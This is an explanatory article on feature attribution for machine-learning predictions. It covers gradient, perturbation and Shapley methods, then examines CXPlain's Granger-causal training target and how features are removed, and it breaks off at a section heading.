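# Causal explanations of model predictions: training a model to estimate feature importance, with uncertainty

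## Importance scores and three ways to compute them

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an importance score, a number for how much that part mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's record and predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use the list to judge whether to rely on the model. Such a list can also expose a broken model. The paper mentions a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem because the correlation was present in both the training and validation data, but a list with the ID number at the top would have revealed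 it.

The target model, written $f$, is the model whose predictions need explaining. Its input $x$ consists of $d$ input features, such as symptoms or blood values in a medical record, words in a text, or pixels or patches of pixels in an image. Each importance score applies to a single prediction, so headache may matter a lot in the prediction for one patient and hardly at all in the prediction for another.

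Importance scores depend on how one chooses to define "mattered." Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method builds in assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that its scores have meaning only relative to those assumptions. Methods also differ in what they require of the target model. Gradient methods differentiate the model, while perturbation methods change the input and query the model again many times. Learned explainers are separate models trained in advance to output the scores directly.

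### Log odds and cross-entropy

Many of these methods measure how far a prediction moves, and for a classifier the two common units are the log odds and the cross-entropy loss. If the target model gives a class the probability $p$, then

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the natural logarithm of the probability for the class divided by the probability against it. The value is zero at even odds, 2.20 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. The cross-entropy loss is

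$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero for a prediction that is certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer, whereas the log odds need only the prediction.

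Suppose two patients have flu. Deleting "sneezing" from the first patient's record lowers the predicted probability of flu from 0.99 to 0.90, and deleting it from the second's lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60. The log odds fall by 2.40 for the first patient and 1.79 for the second, while the loss rises by 0.10 and 0.41. Sneezing therefore matters more to the first patient's prediction when measured in log odds, but more to the second's when measured by the loss. Within a single prediction, both measures always rank the features in the same order. The difference between patients matters for CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019), the best-known learned explainer of the causal kind, which is trained on changes in the loss but tested on changes in the log odds.

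### Gradient methods

The simplest score is a derivative:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves a tiny distance from its present value and all other features stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network give the derivatives for all features at once. This method requires a differentiable model, which rules out random forests, and access to the model's internals, which rules out models that can only be queried.

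A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and that can mislead badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and collects gradients on the way from one to the other:

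$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A feature's integrated gradients score is the difference between its value and its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the difference is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

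They also offered proofs that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each for a stated class of methods. None of these theorems determines which baseline to use, and different baselines can give very different scores, each correct for the comparison it makes. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of $(0, 0)$ splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of $(1, 0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$.

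SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are two other gradient methods that often appear in comparisons. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle from image explanations. Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map's values, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map that scores regions rather than individual pixels.

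### Perturbation methods

A user who can only query the target model can still change the input and observe the output. The simplest approach is to remove only feature $i$ and record the removal effect $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that feature. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the feature needs a replacement, and the rule for choosing it is the removal method.

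For images, the procedure is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they moved a grey square across the picture and measured the classifier's output at each position. Each position requires a forward pass, and the size of the square affects the result. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a fair compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

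Removing one feature at a time has a blind spot. Imagine a model that outputs 1 if a patient has a cough or a fever, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing either symptom changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although the prediction rests on them entirely. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this by removing each feature in many different contexts:

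$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is added. In the example, cough comes before fever half the time and raises the output by 1. Otherwise it comes second and adds nothing, so its score is one half. Fever has the same score.

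An exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which is more than a million for 20 features, so practical methods use a sample. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random groups of features off, queries the target model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. Its coefficients are the importance scores, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short. In 2016, explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

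KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, keeps the regression but drops the cap and changes the weights. An altered input that retains $m$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}.$$

With ten features, an input that keeps or loses just one of them gets 70 times the weight of an input that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every subset included, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, the regression uses only a sample of the subsets, so the scores are estimates. The same paper also describes Deep SHAP, a faster gradient method for neural networks. It approximates Shapley values in a few passes by sending contributions, measured against a reference input, backwards through the layers. The approximation depends on simplifying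 assumptions, including that the features are independent.

### Learned explainers

Perturbation methods repeat their calculations for every new input. The developers of a learned explainer run the computationally intensive calculations once, on a set of training inputs, and train a second model to predict the results. The explanations are called amortised because the trained model can then produce each one in a single pass. An older approach, the mimic model, trains a decision tree or a set of rules to copy the target model, so that people can read the copy. A learned explainer outputs importance scores and leaves the target model unchanged, whereas a mimic model outputs its own predictions, and Schwab and Karlen point out that nothing guarantees these match the target model's.

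Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating a missing feature. Štrumbelj and colleagues developed the earliest method of this kind for explaining single predictions in 2009. They trained a separate model for each subset of the features, which takes about a thousand models for ten features, and combined the differences between their predictions into Shapley values. A 2010 version used one model and averaged its predictions over random values for the missing features. Zeiler and Fergus then popularized removing one feature at a time for images.

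Dabkowski and Gal introduced the learning step in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). Earlier work ran a new optimisation for every image to find the mask, the part of the picture whose removal most damages the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce a mask immediately. They trained one network for each of three image classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet pictures each time, and the masks differed between classifiers. Those for AlexNet, the weakest of the three, covered somewhat larger areas, possibly because AlexNet needs more evidence to recognise an object. In 2019, Schwab and Karlen's CXPlain turned explanation into ordinary supervised learning by training a model to predict the effect of removing each feature, for a target model of any type.

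A trained explainer reduces the total number of target-model evaluations only after it has explained more inputs than it was trained on. Schwab and Karlen count $N(d+1)$ evaluations to prepare the training data for $N$ inputs with $d$ features. Each input is evaluated once with all features present and once with each feature removed. With 10,000 inputs and 100 features, that is 1.01 million evaluations, the same number needed to explain 10,000 predictions by direct removal.

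| Method | Access to the target model | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Gradient, Grad-CAM | gradients | one forward and backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | one such pass per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | usually 20 to 300 such passes |
| Deep SHAP | network internals | a few passes |
| Occlusion | queries | one query per region, plus one |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | queries | often thousands of queries |
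| Exact Shapley values | queries | $2^d$ queries |
| Learned explainer (CXPlain) | queries, during training only | one pass through the explainer |

### Scores that change

By 2019, researchers had good reason to doubt the precision of importance scores. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on the same input and recorded which features it selected. One test used artificial data with eight features, which a decision tree divided into six regions. In each region, only three features, known in advance, determined the label. The selected features varied from run to run. LIME also tended to select the features that the tree used to divide the data, even in regions where others determined the label. In one such region, LIME selected the right features when the samples came from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide.

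LIME's selection of features can vary by chance, and it can also be wrong because the neighbourhood is too wide. More samples would reduce the chance variation but would not correct the error caused by the wide neighbourhood. The selection does not always vary much. When Zhang and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on an imitation of COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, they got nearly the same features each time, including race and age. But a user can't tell from a single run whether the features LIME selects would change if it were run again.

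Methods without random sampling have a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues, who constructed pairs of inputs that people cannot tell apart and a neural network labels identically, but whose explanations differ vastly. Running a gradient method twice on the same input would not reveal this weakness, because both runs give the same explanation.

A learned explainer adds another source of error because it is also a model and may predict the scores badly for some inputs. Schwab and Karlen criticise most earlier methods for not showing users when a score is unreliable. They train several explainers on resampled versions of the training data, take the median of their scores as the importance estimate, and use the spread of those scores to measure uncertainty.

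## What the explainer is trained to predict, and in what sense it is causal

CXPlain's explainer learns by supervision to predict an importance score for every feature of an input. Schwab and Karlen compute the scores it trains on by running the target model with and without each feature and comparing the losses. They call this a causal objective, based on a definition of causality that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969.

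### From two losses to a share

Take a training input $x$ with the correct answer $y$. The target model's loss with all features present, and its loss without feature $i$, are

$$\varepsilon = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\setminus i} = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\big).$$

The difference between them is the removal effect, measured in units of loss:

$$\Delta_i = \varepsilon_{\setminus i} - \varepsilon.$$

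A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the model does worse without the feature, so the feature was helping it towards the correct answer. The last step divides each difference by the sum of all of them:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta_j}.$$

The explainer learns to output these shares. The definition works for any loss that compares a prediction with a correct answer and returns one number, such as squared error in regression or cross-entropy in classification. The user also has to choose how to remove a feature, such as by setting it to zero or to its mean.

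Suppose a model uses three features, A, B and C, to predict whether a patient has flu. The patient does have flu, and the model gives flu a probability of 0.90. Removing A lowers the probability to 0.60, removing B lowers it to 0.80, and removing C raises it to 0.92.

| Input | Probability of flu | Loss | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.90 | 0.105 | | |
| Without A | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
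| Without B | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.118 | 0.23 |
| Without C | 0.92 | 0.083 | −0.022 | −0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. For A it is $\ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.405$.

Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1 but discards the size of the drops in probability. For example, a second patient might have only two relevant features, with the probability of flu falling from 0.990 to 0.986 without one and to 0.989 without the other. The shares are 0.80 and 0.20, although removing either feature barely changes the prediction. A share of 0.80 therefore shows that a feature mattered more than the others in the same prediction, but not whether any of them mattered much.

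Schwab and Karlen place the shares between 0 and 1, but their formula does not guarantee this. In the example, C's share is negative, and the shares of A and B add up to more than 1. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* describes a related method, which retrains the model without a feature and compares the performance. There too, a feature's importance is negative if the model improves without it.

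The explainer's training loss takes the logarithm of every share, so negative values have to be replaced before the explainer can learn from them. Neither the definition nor the guide that Schwab and Karlen published with their software gives a rule for this, though the guide does describe the choice of loss and removal method. One option is to set negative values to zero before dividing, which gives A, B and C shares of 0.77, 0.23 and 0. Another is to drop the minus signs, which gives 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. Schwab and Karlen drop the signs in their experiments when they put the finished scores of different methods on a common scale. The two rules nearly agree for this patient because the model's prediction is right and most of the evidence points the same way.

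### Granger's definition

Granger was looking for a test of causality that needs only observed data. In his definition, $X$ causes $Y$ if someone who uses all available information can predict $Y$ better than someone who uses everything except $X$. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, writes the negative case as an equation between two expected losses:

$$R\big(Y^{t+1} \mid Y^t, Z^t\big) = R\big(Y^{t+1} \mid X^t, Y^t, Z^t\big).$$

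$Y^t$ and $X^t$ are the values of the two variables up to time $t$, and $Z^t$ is the side information, meaning everything else the forecaster knows. If the equation holds, $X$ adds nothing to the forecast of the next value of $Y$, so $X$ does not Granger-cause $Y$. Whether $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ depends on what $Z$ contains. For example, barometer readings help to predict storms, so they Granger-cause storms for a forecaster who has no other measurements of air pressure, but not for one who already has them.

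CXPlain keeps Granger's comparison of predictions with and without $X$ but changes the predictor. Granger measured prediction quality by the squared error of the optimal unbiased least-squares predictor, as *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) notes. The best predictor usually changes when $X$ is removed, so a practical test fits a separate model to each set of information. Schwab and Karlen instead use one fixed model and blank out part of its input.

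CXPlain's target and Granger's definition can disagree when two features carry the same information. Suppose a patient's record contains two identical temperature readings and the target model uses only the first. A forecaster who loses the first reading can fit a new model to the second and predict just as well, so neither reading Granger-causes the diagnosis given the other. But blanking out the first reading changes the fixed model's prediction, so CXPlain's target gives that reading all the credit. CXPlain's target is therefore the useful one for finding out what this particular model relies on, while Granger's definition identifies which information is worth having.

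Granger's comparison also concerns an expected loss, an average over many occasions, whereas CXPlain compares losses for each input separately. Extra information never raises the expected loss of the best possible predictor, because that predictor can ignore a useless variable. But extra information can raise a fixed model's loss on a single patient, which is why C can have a negative difference.

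### The attentive mixture of experts

The loss difference and its normalisation come from an earlier model. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, wanted a neural network that produces a prediction and its importance scores together. Their network contains one small network, called an expert, for each feature, and no expert sees any feature but its own. Each expert $i$ makes a contribution $c_i$, and a separate gating network, which sees the internal states of all experts, assigns it an attention factor $a_i$. The prediction is the weighted sum

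$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i c_i.$$

Ordinary training does not push the attention factors to reflect feature importance, although they seem to be natural importance scores because each feature can affect the prediction only through its own expert. The gating networks can even learn to assign a factor of 1 to a single expert and 0 to the others.

Schwab and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, which pulls the attention factors towards the shares $\omega_i$. To compute the shares, they trained auxiliary predictors alongside the main network. One receives the internal states of all experts, and each of the others receives all but one. The rise in loss from the complete auxiliary predictor to the one without expert $i$ is $\Delta_i$. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two goals:

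$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}.$$

On held-out data, the importance loss also estimates how good the explanations are likely to be on new inputs, since it measures how far the attention factors are from the shares they should match.

The drawback of the attentive mixture of experts is that it explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that already has a random forest would have to replace that forest. CXPlain keeps the training target but drops the architecture, so it works with any model. But in the earlier network, the loss without feature $i$ comes from a predictor trained to work without that feature, much as Granger's definition requires, whereas in CXPlain it comes from a model that may never have been trained on inputs with that feature removed. CXPlain is therefore further from Granger's definition, and its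 loss differences depend more on how the user removes a feature.

### The case for calling the scores causal

Granger's definition assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. If a relevant variable is missing, $X$ may only be a proxy for it. Schwab and Karlen concede that observational data cannot confirm either assumption in general, but argue that both hold for a machine-learning model. The inputs always precede the output because the model computes the output from them, and if the hardware and software are deterministic, nothing outside the inputs affects the output. A model that draws random numbers while it predicts would violate the first assumption, since its output could change with no feature removed.

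The argument is sound for the model's output, but the formula compares that output with the correct answer, for which both assumptions can fail. A flu infection comes before the sneezing, and whether the patient has flu depends on much that no medical record contains. A narrower causal claim still holds because, once the correct answer is fixed, the loss depends only on the inputs, so removing a feature causes whatever change in the loss follows. Schwab and Karlen make nearly this claim in their summary, where they describe the scores as the degree to which features caused an improvement in the model's predictive performance.

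Most machine-learning researchers expect something else from the word "causal". They associate it with Judea Pearl, whose theory defines causes by interventions. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the idea with one of Pearl's examples, a lawn sprinkler next to a pavement. The season affects both the rain and how long the owner runs the sprinkler. Someone who picks out the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes gets an unrepresentative mix of seasons, and with it an unrepresentative amount of rain. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes whatever the season breaks that link. The two procedures can give different probabilities of a slippery pavement, and Pearl marks the second with a special operator:

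$$p(\text{slippery} \mid d = 10) \quad\text{against}\quad p\big(\text{slippery} \mid \text{do}(d = 10)\big).$$

The public reviews of CXPlain from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) show how strong this expectation was. One reviewer, a self-described fan of Pearl's theory, was disappointed to find deep in the methods section that the paper did not use it, and asked for an early statement that the paper was about Granger causality. Another worried that most readers would take the paper to be about interventions and get confused. Schwab and Karlen replied in a published response that they wanted to identify the inputs that explain the prediction the model had made, not to estimate what would happen if a feature's value changed. The second reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 but still asked for a more careful definition of "causal". Even so, the published abstract has only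 the phrase "causal learning task", and the paper first mentions Granger in the methods section.

Blanking out a feature and rerunning the model is an intervention, in Pearl's sense, on the model's input. The experimenter changes one value and leaves the rest of the record alone, and so does not need to find patients without a temperature reading, who may differ from the others in other ways. Covert and colleagues connect feature removal with an older idea, John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every respect but one. On this view, the experiment on the model justifies the word "causal", and Granger's main contribution is to measure the result as a loss of predictive accuracy.

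However, the experiment tests only one change, from the feature's present value to its replacement. A user can't tell from a high importance score for body temperature what the model would predict if the patient's fever fell from 39 to 38 degrees. To find out, the user can enter 38 and run the model, as one of the reviewers pointed out.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Here, "causal" refers to causes of the model's behaviour. Schwab and Karlen state that the scores do not indicate any causal relationship between the input and output variables in the real world.

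In the flu example, flu causes sneezing in the body, but the entry "sneezing" causes the model to predict flu. A pill that suppressed the sneezing would lower the predicted probability of flu without changing the infection. A feature can also cause the prediction without any biological link to the disease, as with a patient ID number that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. Conversely, a true cause of flu, such as contact with an infected relative, gets a score of zero if the model does not use it.

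A causal score is good evidence of what the model relies on, but not of how a treatment would affect patients. If a model relies on blood pressure, a doctor can't conclude from this that lowering a patient's blood pressure will help. That conclusion requires a causal model of the patients or an experiment on them.

### Redundant and interacting features

Removing one feature at a time gives an incomplete account even of the model. When the patient has both a cough and a fever, and either is enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing. CXPlain's formula then divides zero by zero, and the shares are undefined. A real neural network rarely produces exact zeros, which is worse in one respect, because the formula then gives a confident ranking that may reflect only numerical noise. For example, differences of 0.0002 and 0.0001 become shares of 0.67 and 0.33.

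A model that requires both a cough and a fever has the opposite problem. Removing either symptom removes the whole output, so the two removal effects add up to twice the output. Normalisation hides this by giving each symptom one half, which is also its Shapley value. Schwab and colleagues had such cases in mind when they wrote that the attentive mixture of experts gives equal credit to features that help only in combination.

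Equal credit within the pair is not enough when there is a third feature. The table compares three models at an input where all three features equal 1. Removing a feature sets it to 0. The correct answer equals the model's output with all features present, and the loss is the absolute error, so the loss rises by as much as the output drops.

| Model | Single removal effects | Shares from single removals | Shares from Shapley values |
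|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| ($x_1$ and $x_2$) $+\ x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| ($x_1$ or $x_2$) $+\ x_3$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |

In the sum, the features act independently, so removing one at a time gives exactly the right shares. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ work only in combination, single removals give the same shares as for the sum, although the pair together contributes one unit of output and $x_3$ contributes one unit alone. A reader who sees only the shares cannot tell these two models apart. When either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough on its own, both get a share of zero, and $x_3$ appears responsible for the whole output.

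A NeurIPS reviewer made the same objection more generally, writing that masking features one by one essentially assumes their contributions are additive, which is very unlikely for a deep network. The reviewer accepted the shortcut as a way to save computation but wanted the paper to acknowledge that it is an extreme approximation. The objection is correct, and it matters particularly for images, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Removing a single pixel is therefore unlikely to change a prediction much, so Schwab and Karlen group adjacent pixels into patches. Grouping solves the problem within a patch, but it doesn't help if a classifier can recognise a gorilla from either the face or the hands and the two lie in different patches.

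CXPlain needs far less computation than exact Shapley values because it considers only one removal per feature, and for the same reason it misses redundancy between features. Schwab and colleagues attribute the saving to what each approach measures: Shapley values divide up the model's output, while their own scores concern the reduction in its error. But the choice between output and error doesn't affect how many subsets of features a method must evaluate. Covert and colleagues treat that choice as independent of how a method combines its removals, and their list of methods includes LossSHAP, which computes Shapley values for the loss.

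### Dependence on the correct answer

Computing each difference $\Delta_i$ requires the correct answer $y$, which is why CXPlain trains an explainer. One reviewer asked why anyone should train one after computing the shares. Schwab and Karlen agree that this is unnecessary for inputs with known answers, and suggest using the shares directly. In practice, people want explanations for new predictions, where the answer is unknown and the formula cannot be applied. The released software therefore needs labels to train the explainer but not to run it.

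The dependence on labels also changes what the scores mean when the target model is wrong. If the patient in the first example had the same record and predicted probabilities but did not have flu, the loss would depend on the probability of "no flu", which is 0.10 with all features, 0.40 without A, 0.20 without B and 0.08 without C. The differences would be −1.386, −0.693 and 0.223. A and B would have negative values because they lowered the probability of the correct answer, and C would have a positive one because it raised that probability slightly. The resulting shares depend heavily on how one handles the negative values.

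| Treatment of negative differences | Shares of A, B, C if the patient has flu | Shares of A, B, C if not |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as written | 0.81, 0.23, −0.04 | 0.75, 0.37, −0.12 |
| Set to zero | 0.77, 0.23, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Drop the minus sign | 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

The formula as written divides negative differences by a negative total, so A gets a large positive share even though it hurt the prediction most. Setting negative values to zero gives all the importance to C, the only feature that helped the prediction. That is a defensible answer to what helped the model, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know why the model predicted flu. Dropping the minus signs correctly identifies A as the most influential feature but hides whether it helped or hurt.

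A trained explainer receives no label, so it cannot determine which column applies. It will tend to output the shares typical of similar training inputs. The two image classifiers in Schwab and Karlen's main tests had accuracies of 99.85% and 96.73%, so an explainer for models like these would be trained on few wrong predictions and would mostly explain a new wrong prediction as if it were right. This matters because, as another NeurIPS reviewer argued, people may need explanations most when they investigate failures.

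The same reviewer found a case in which the target misses a feature completely. Suppose an image shows a cat, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "fox" 0.2 and "cat" 0.1. Without the patch containing the ears, the probabilities for dog and fox swap, while cat stays at 0.1. The ears determined which wrong answer the classifier gave, but they get a score of zero. This is because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the loss is 2.30 with or without the ears.

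A different loss would avoid this. Some methods in Covert and colleagues' list, including L2X, which selects a small set of informative features for each prediction, compare the model's output on the reduced input with its output on the full input. In the cat example, one such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, is 0.63 instead of zero. It is also never negative, because no reduced input can reproduce the model's original output better than the full input does. Comparing outputs also fits Granger's definition better than CXPlain's formula does, because the quantity to predict is the model's output, for which the two assumptions hold. CXPlain's software lets users choose the loss and supply the labels, so they could use the model's own predictions as labels. The scores would then cover wrong predictions as well as right ones, but they would no longer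 show which features made the model more accurate.

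## How a feature is removed

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. CXPlain's training target depends on the replacement method, so the same feature of the same prediction can get a high score under one method and zero under another.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes each explanation method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into scores. The paper lists CXPlain as setting features to zero, measuring the loss on one prediction, and removing one feature at a time. Occlusion differs only in measuring the prediction instead of the loss. Because the choices are independent, a developer can change CXPlain's removal method and keep everything else.

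Let $S$ be the set of features that stay, $x_S$ their values, and $\bar S$ the set of removed features. A removal method defines $F(x_S)$, the prediction from $x_S$ alone. $F$ should equal the target model $f$ when no feature is missing, and it should not depend on the values of the features in $\bar S$. Some popular methods break the second rule. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes, such as mountains, recognisable. When LIME removes a category from a table, it draws a replacement from all the other categories, so the replacement still carries information about the original.

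### Fixed values

The simplest removal method replaces each missing feature with a fixed value $r$:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Zero is a poor replacement value when it already has a meaning in the data. In a medical record, a zero for sneezing means that the patient does not sneeze, so the removal effect compares sneezing with not sneezing rather than with not knowing whether the patient sneezes. Covert and colleagues found a similar problem with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose black background pixels are stored as zeros. Replacing these pixels with zeros changed nothing, so they always received an importance score of zero, even though the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

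The feature's mean is a less extreme replacement, but it may be a value that no real input has. If half of all patients sneeze, the mean is 0.5, but the model has only received records with a 0 or a 1 for sneezing.

### Averages over plausible values

Marginal removal averages the prediction over many replacement values, drawn from the data without regard to the features that stay:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

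In practice, the program takes $K$ rows of the dataset, copies the missing features from each into the input, and averages the $K$ predictions. This gives the same result as mean replacement if the model is linear, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose four patients in five have a temperature of 37 degrees, the fifth has 39.5, and the model outputs 1 above 38 degrees and 0 below. The mean temperature is 37.5, so mean replacement gives 0, while marginal removal gives 0.2, the share of patients with a fever.

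Conditional removal draws the missing values only from inputs that match the features that stay:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

If a record shows chills and sweating, the replacement temperatures come from patients with those symptoms, so most of them will be high. Covert and colleagues prove that drawing replacements this way is the only removal method consistent with both the model and the distribution of the data. They treat the model's output as an estimate of the probability of each answer given all the features. By the laws of probability, the estimate given only some of the features must then be the average of the model's output over the missing values, weighted by how likely those values are given the known features. Other methods can be consistent with the model under a different data distribution. Replacing features with zeros, for example,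 is correct if the missing features are always zero.

With $K = 100$, marginal removal raises the number of target-model evaluations needed to prepare 10,000 training inputs with 100 features from 1.01 million to about 100 million. Conditional removal also needs matching inputs, which a large or continuous dataset may not contain. Researchers therefore approximate the conditional distribution, for instance by assuming a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or by training a generative model to fill in the missing values.

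Text is an exception, because many text models accept inputs of any length and a user can delete a word. Then $F(x_S)$ is $f(x_S)$, the model's output on the shorter text. But deleting "not" from "The food was not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting "food" leaves an ungrammatical one. Part of the removal effect of "food" may therefore come from the broken grammar. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, though the model may not have learned what the placeholder means. Conditional removal for text replaces the word with likely ones, such as "service" or "coffee" in place of "food".

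### Two readings of the same fever

The difference between marginal and conditional removal is easiest to see with a model that ignores one of two correlated features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$ and each is 1 half the time. For example, the features could be readings from two thermometers that both record whether a patient has a fever, with the model using only the first. The table shows the scores for a patient with a fever, for whom both features are 1.

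| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from $x_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from $x_2$ alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction from neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal effect of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removal effect of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the prediction based on $x_2$ alone. Marginal removal fills in $x_1$ from random patients, half of whom have a fever. Conditional removal fills it in from patients whose second thermometer also shows a fever, so it recovers $x_1$ exactly. The unused thermometer then gets half the credit in the Shapley values. If the thermometers agree for only 90% of patients, it still gets credit, and the conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$.

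CXPlain removes one feature at a time, so the unused thermometer gets no credit under either removal method. Conditional removal instead reduces the credit given to the thermometer that the model uses. Suppose the thermometers agree for 90% of patients and the model outputs $x_1 + x_3$, where $x_3$ is an unrelated symptom that half of all patients have. For a patient with all three features, marginal removal lowers the output by 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_3$, so their shares are equal. Conditional removal lowers it by 0.1 and 0.5, so the shares are 0.17 and 0.83. Covert and colleagues observed the same effect on MNIST. When they removed single pixels with a close approximation of the conditional distribution, the removal effects were tiny and the resulting map was mostly noise, probably because the missing pixel could be predicted from the others.

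### The dispute over the right distribution

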